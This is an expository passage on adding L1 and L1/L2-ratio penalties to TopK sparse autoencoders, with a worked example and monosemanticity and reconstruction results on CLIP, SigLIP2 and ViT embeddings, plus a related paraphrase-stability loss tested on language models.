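TopK's loss leaves the unselected activations alone. A latent with a pre-activation just below the cutoff costs nothing, even if it responds moderately to thousands of unrelated inputs. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini keep the fixed k and add a penalty on the activations before the selection. Write a for the activations after the ReLU but before TopK, z for those that TopK keeps, and N for the number of inputs in the batch. Their first penalty is an L1 penalty on the unselected activations only:

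$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N} \big\lVert \mu \odot (a^{(b)} - z^{(b)}) \big\rVert_1$$

The second is the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector, for all the activations:

$$R_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert \mu \odot a^{(b)} \rVert_1}{\lVert \mu \odot a^{(b)} \rVert_2}$$

In both formulas, the mask μ is 1 for each latent that TopK selects on at least one input in the batch and 0 for the others. The operator ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

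Suppose input A from the earlier example belongs to a batch in which TopK selects each of the first three latents for at least one input but never selects the fourth. The first penalty on A is then 2.2, the only unselected value that the mask keeps. The penalty pushes this value towards zero but doesn't act on 3.0 and 2.5, so it doesn't directly shrink the activations that the decoder uses.

The ratio for A is 7.7 divided by 4.48, or 1.72. Its square, 2.95, is an effective count of active latents, calculated with the same formula that Gao and colleagues used for affected token predictions. Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by shrinking them all. Minimizing the ratio pushes down values below ‖a‖₂²/‖a‖₁ and pushes up values above it. For input A, this threshold is 2.6, so the penalty raises 3.0 and lowers 2.5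 and 2.2.

The mask exempts latents that TopK doesn't select for any input in the batch from the penalty. These latents get no gradient from the reconstruction, so a penalty would push their activations down with nothing to push them back up. On CLIP embeddings of the Open Images collection with k = 32, training with the first penalty left 40 of the 8,192 latents dead with the mask and 2,514 without it. The difference was much smaller at k = 128, where TopK selects more latents in each batch.

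### Results on three vision models

Jacquier and colleagues tested both penalties on embeddings from CLIP, from SigLIP2, another model trained on images and text, and from a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. They measured interpretability with a monosemanticity score, the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, weighted by how strongly each image activates it. Similarity here means the cosine similarity of the images' embeddings. The mean scores on the ImageNet collection, over three seeds, were:

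| Model | k | TopK | With L1 on unselected activations | With L1/L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP | 64 | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.432 |
| SigLIP2 | 32 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2 | 64 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| SigLIP2 | 128 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.561 |
| ViT | 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| ViT | 64 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
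| ViT | 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 |

The L1 penalty raised the score in all nine settings here and in all nine on Open Images, but by very different amounts. At k = 32, the gain was 37% on the ViT and about 1% on SigLIP2. On CLIP and SigLIP2, an autoencoder with the L1 penalty at k = 64 scored higher than plain TopK at k = 32 and reconstructed much better. The penalty therefore more than offset the drop in score from doubling k on these two models, but not on the ViT.

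A measure based on ImageNet's labels supports these results. For each latent, it is the share of activating images that belong to the most common class among them. At k = 32, adding the L1 penalty raised the average share from 24% to 38% on the ViT, from 22% to 28% on CLIP and from 29% to 31% on SigLIP2.

The L1 penalty lowered explained variance by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the ratio penalty raised it, by up to 2.4 points on the ViT. Because an extra term in the loss can't lower the smallest possible reconstruction error on the training data, the improvement implies that plain TopK training must have either stopped short of its best solution or overfitted the training images.

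The ratio penalty improved monosemanticity less but made the autoencoders less dependent on the training k. Keeping fewer latents than in training raised the error less than it did with plain TopK. Keeping more latents than in training raises the error with plain TopK, a problem that Multi-TopK also addresses, but did not raise it noticeably with either penalty. The ratio penalty also concentrated more of the information in the strongest activations. For CLIP at k = 64, a classifier given only the few strongest latents of each image was more accurate with the ratio penalty, though the advantage nearly disappeared when it was given 32.

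### TopK together with L1

These results weaken the case for treating TopK and L1 as alternatives. Most of the known harm from L1 occurred when it both controlled the number of active latents and penalized the values used by the decoder. Neither condition holds when TopK fixes the count and the penalty applies only to unselected activations. Jacquier and colleagues tested this by extending the L1 penalty to the selected activations. Reconstruction then worsened much faster as the penalty grew, and the best monosemanticity score was lower. The results for Gated SAEs on GPT-2 are consistent with this.

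The penalty brings back a weight to tune. Across models, datasets and values of k, the best weight ranged from 0.00008 to 0.001 for the L1 version and from 0.0002 to 0.02 for the ratio version. A poor choice matters less than in an ordinary L1 autoencoder, because it can't push the number of active latents above k, and monosemanticity improved over a broad range of weights.

All of this evidence comes from image embeddings. For language models, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested a different addition to the TopK loss. They measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. For fairly rare latents on GPT-2, this share fell from 65% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 128, even though reconstruction improved. Many of these latents were only just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording let other latents displace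 them from the top k.

Their extra loss trains the latents active on a text to stay ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. At k = 128, it raised the share on new texts from 47% to 56% and left reconstruction almost unchanged. The gain was under 2 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the share fell slightly on Gemma-2-9B. An added loss can also improve TopK latents in a language model, then, but the benefit depends heavily on the model. Neither group tested whether its addition makes latents recur more reliably across seeds, the main advantage of L1 autoencoders over TopK.
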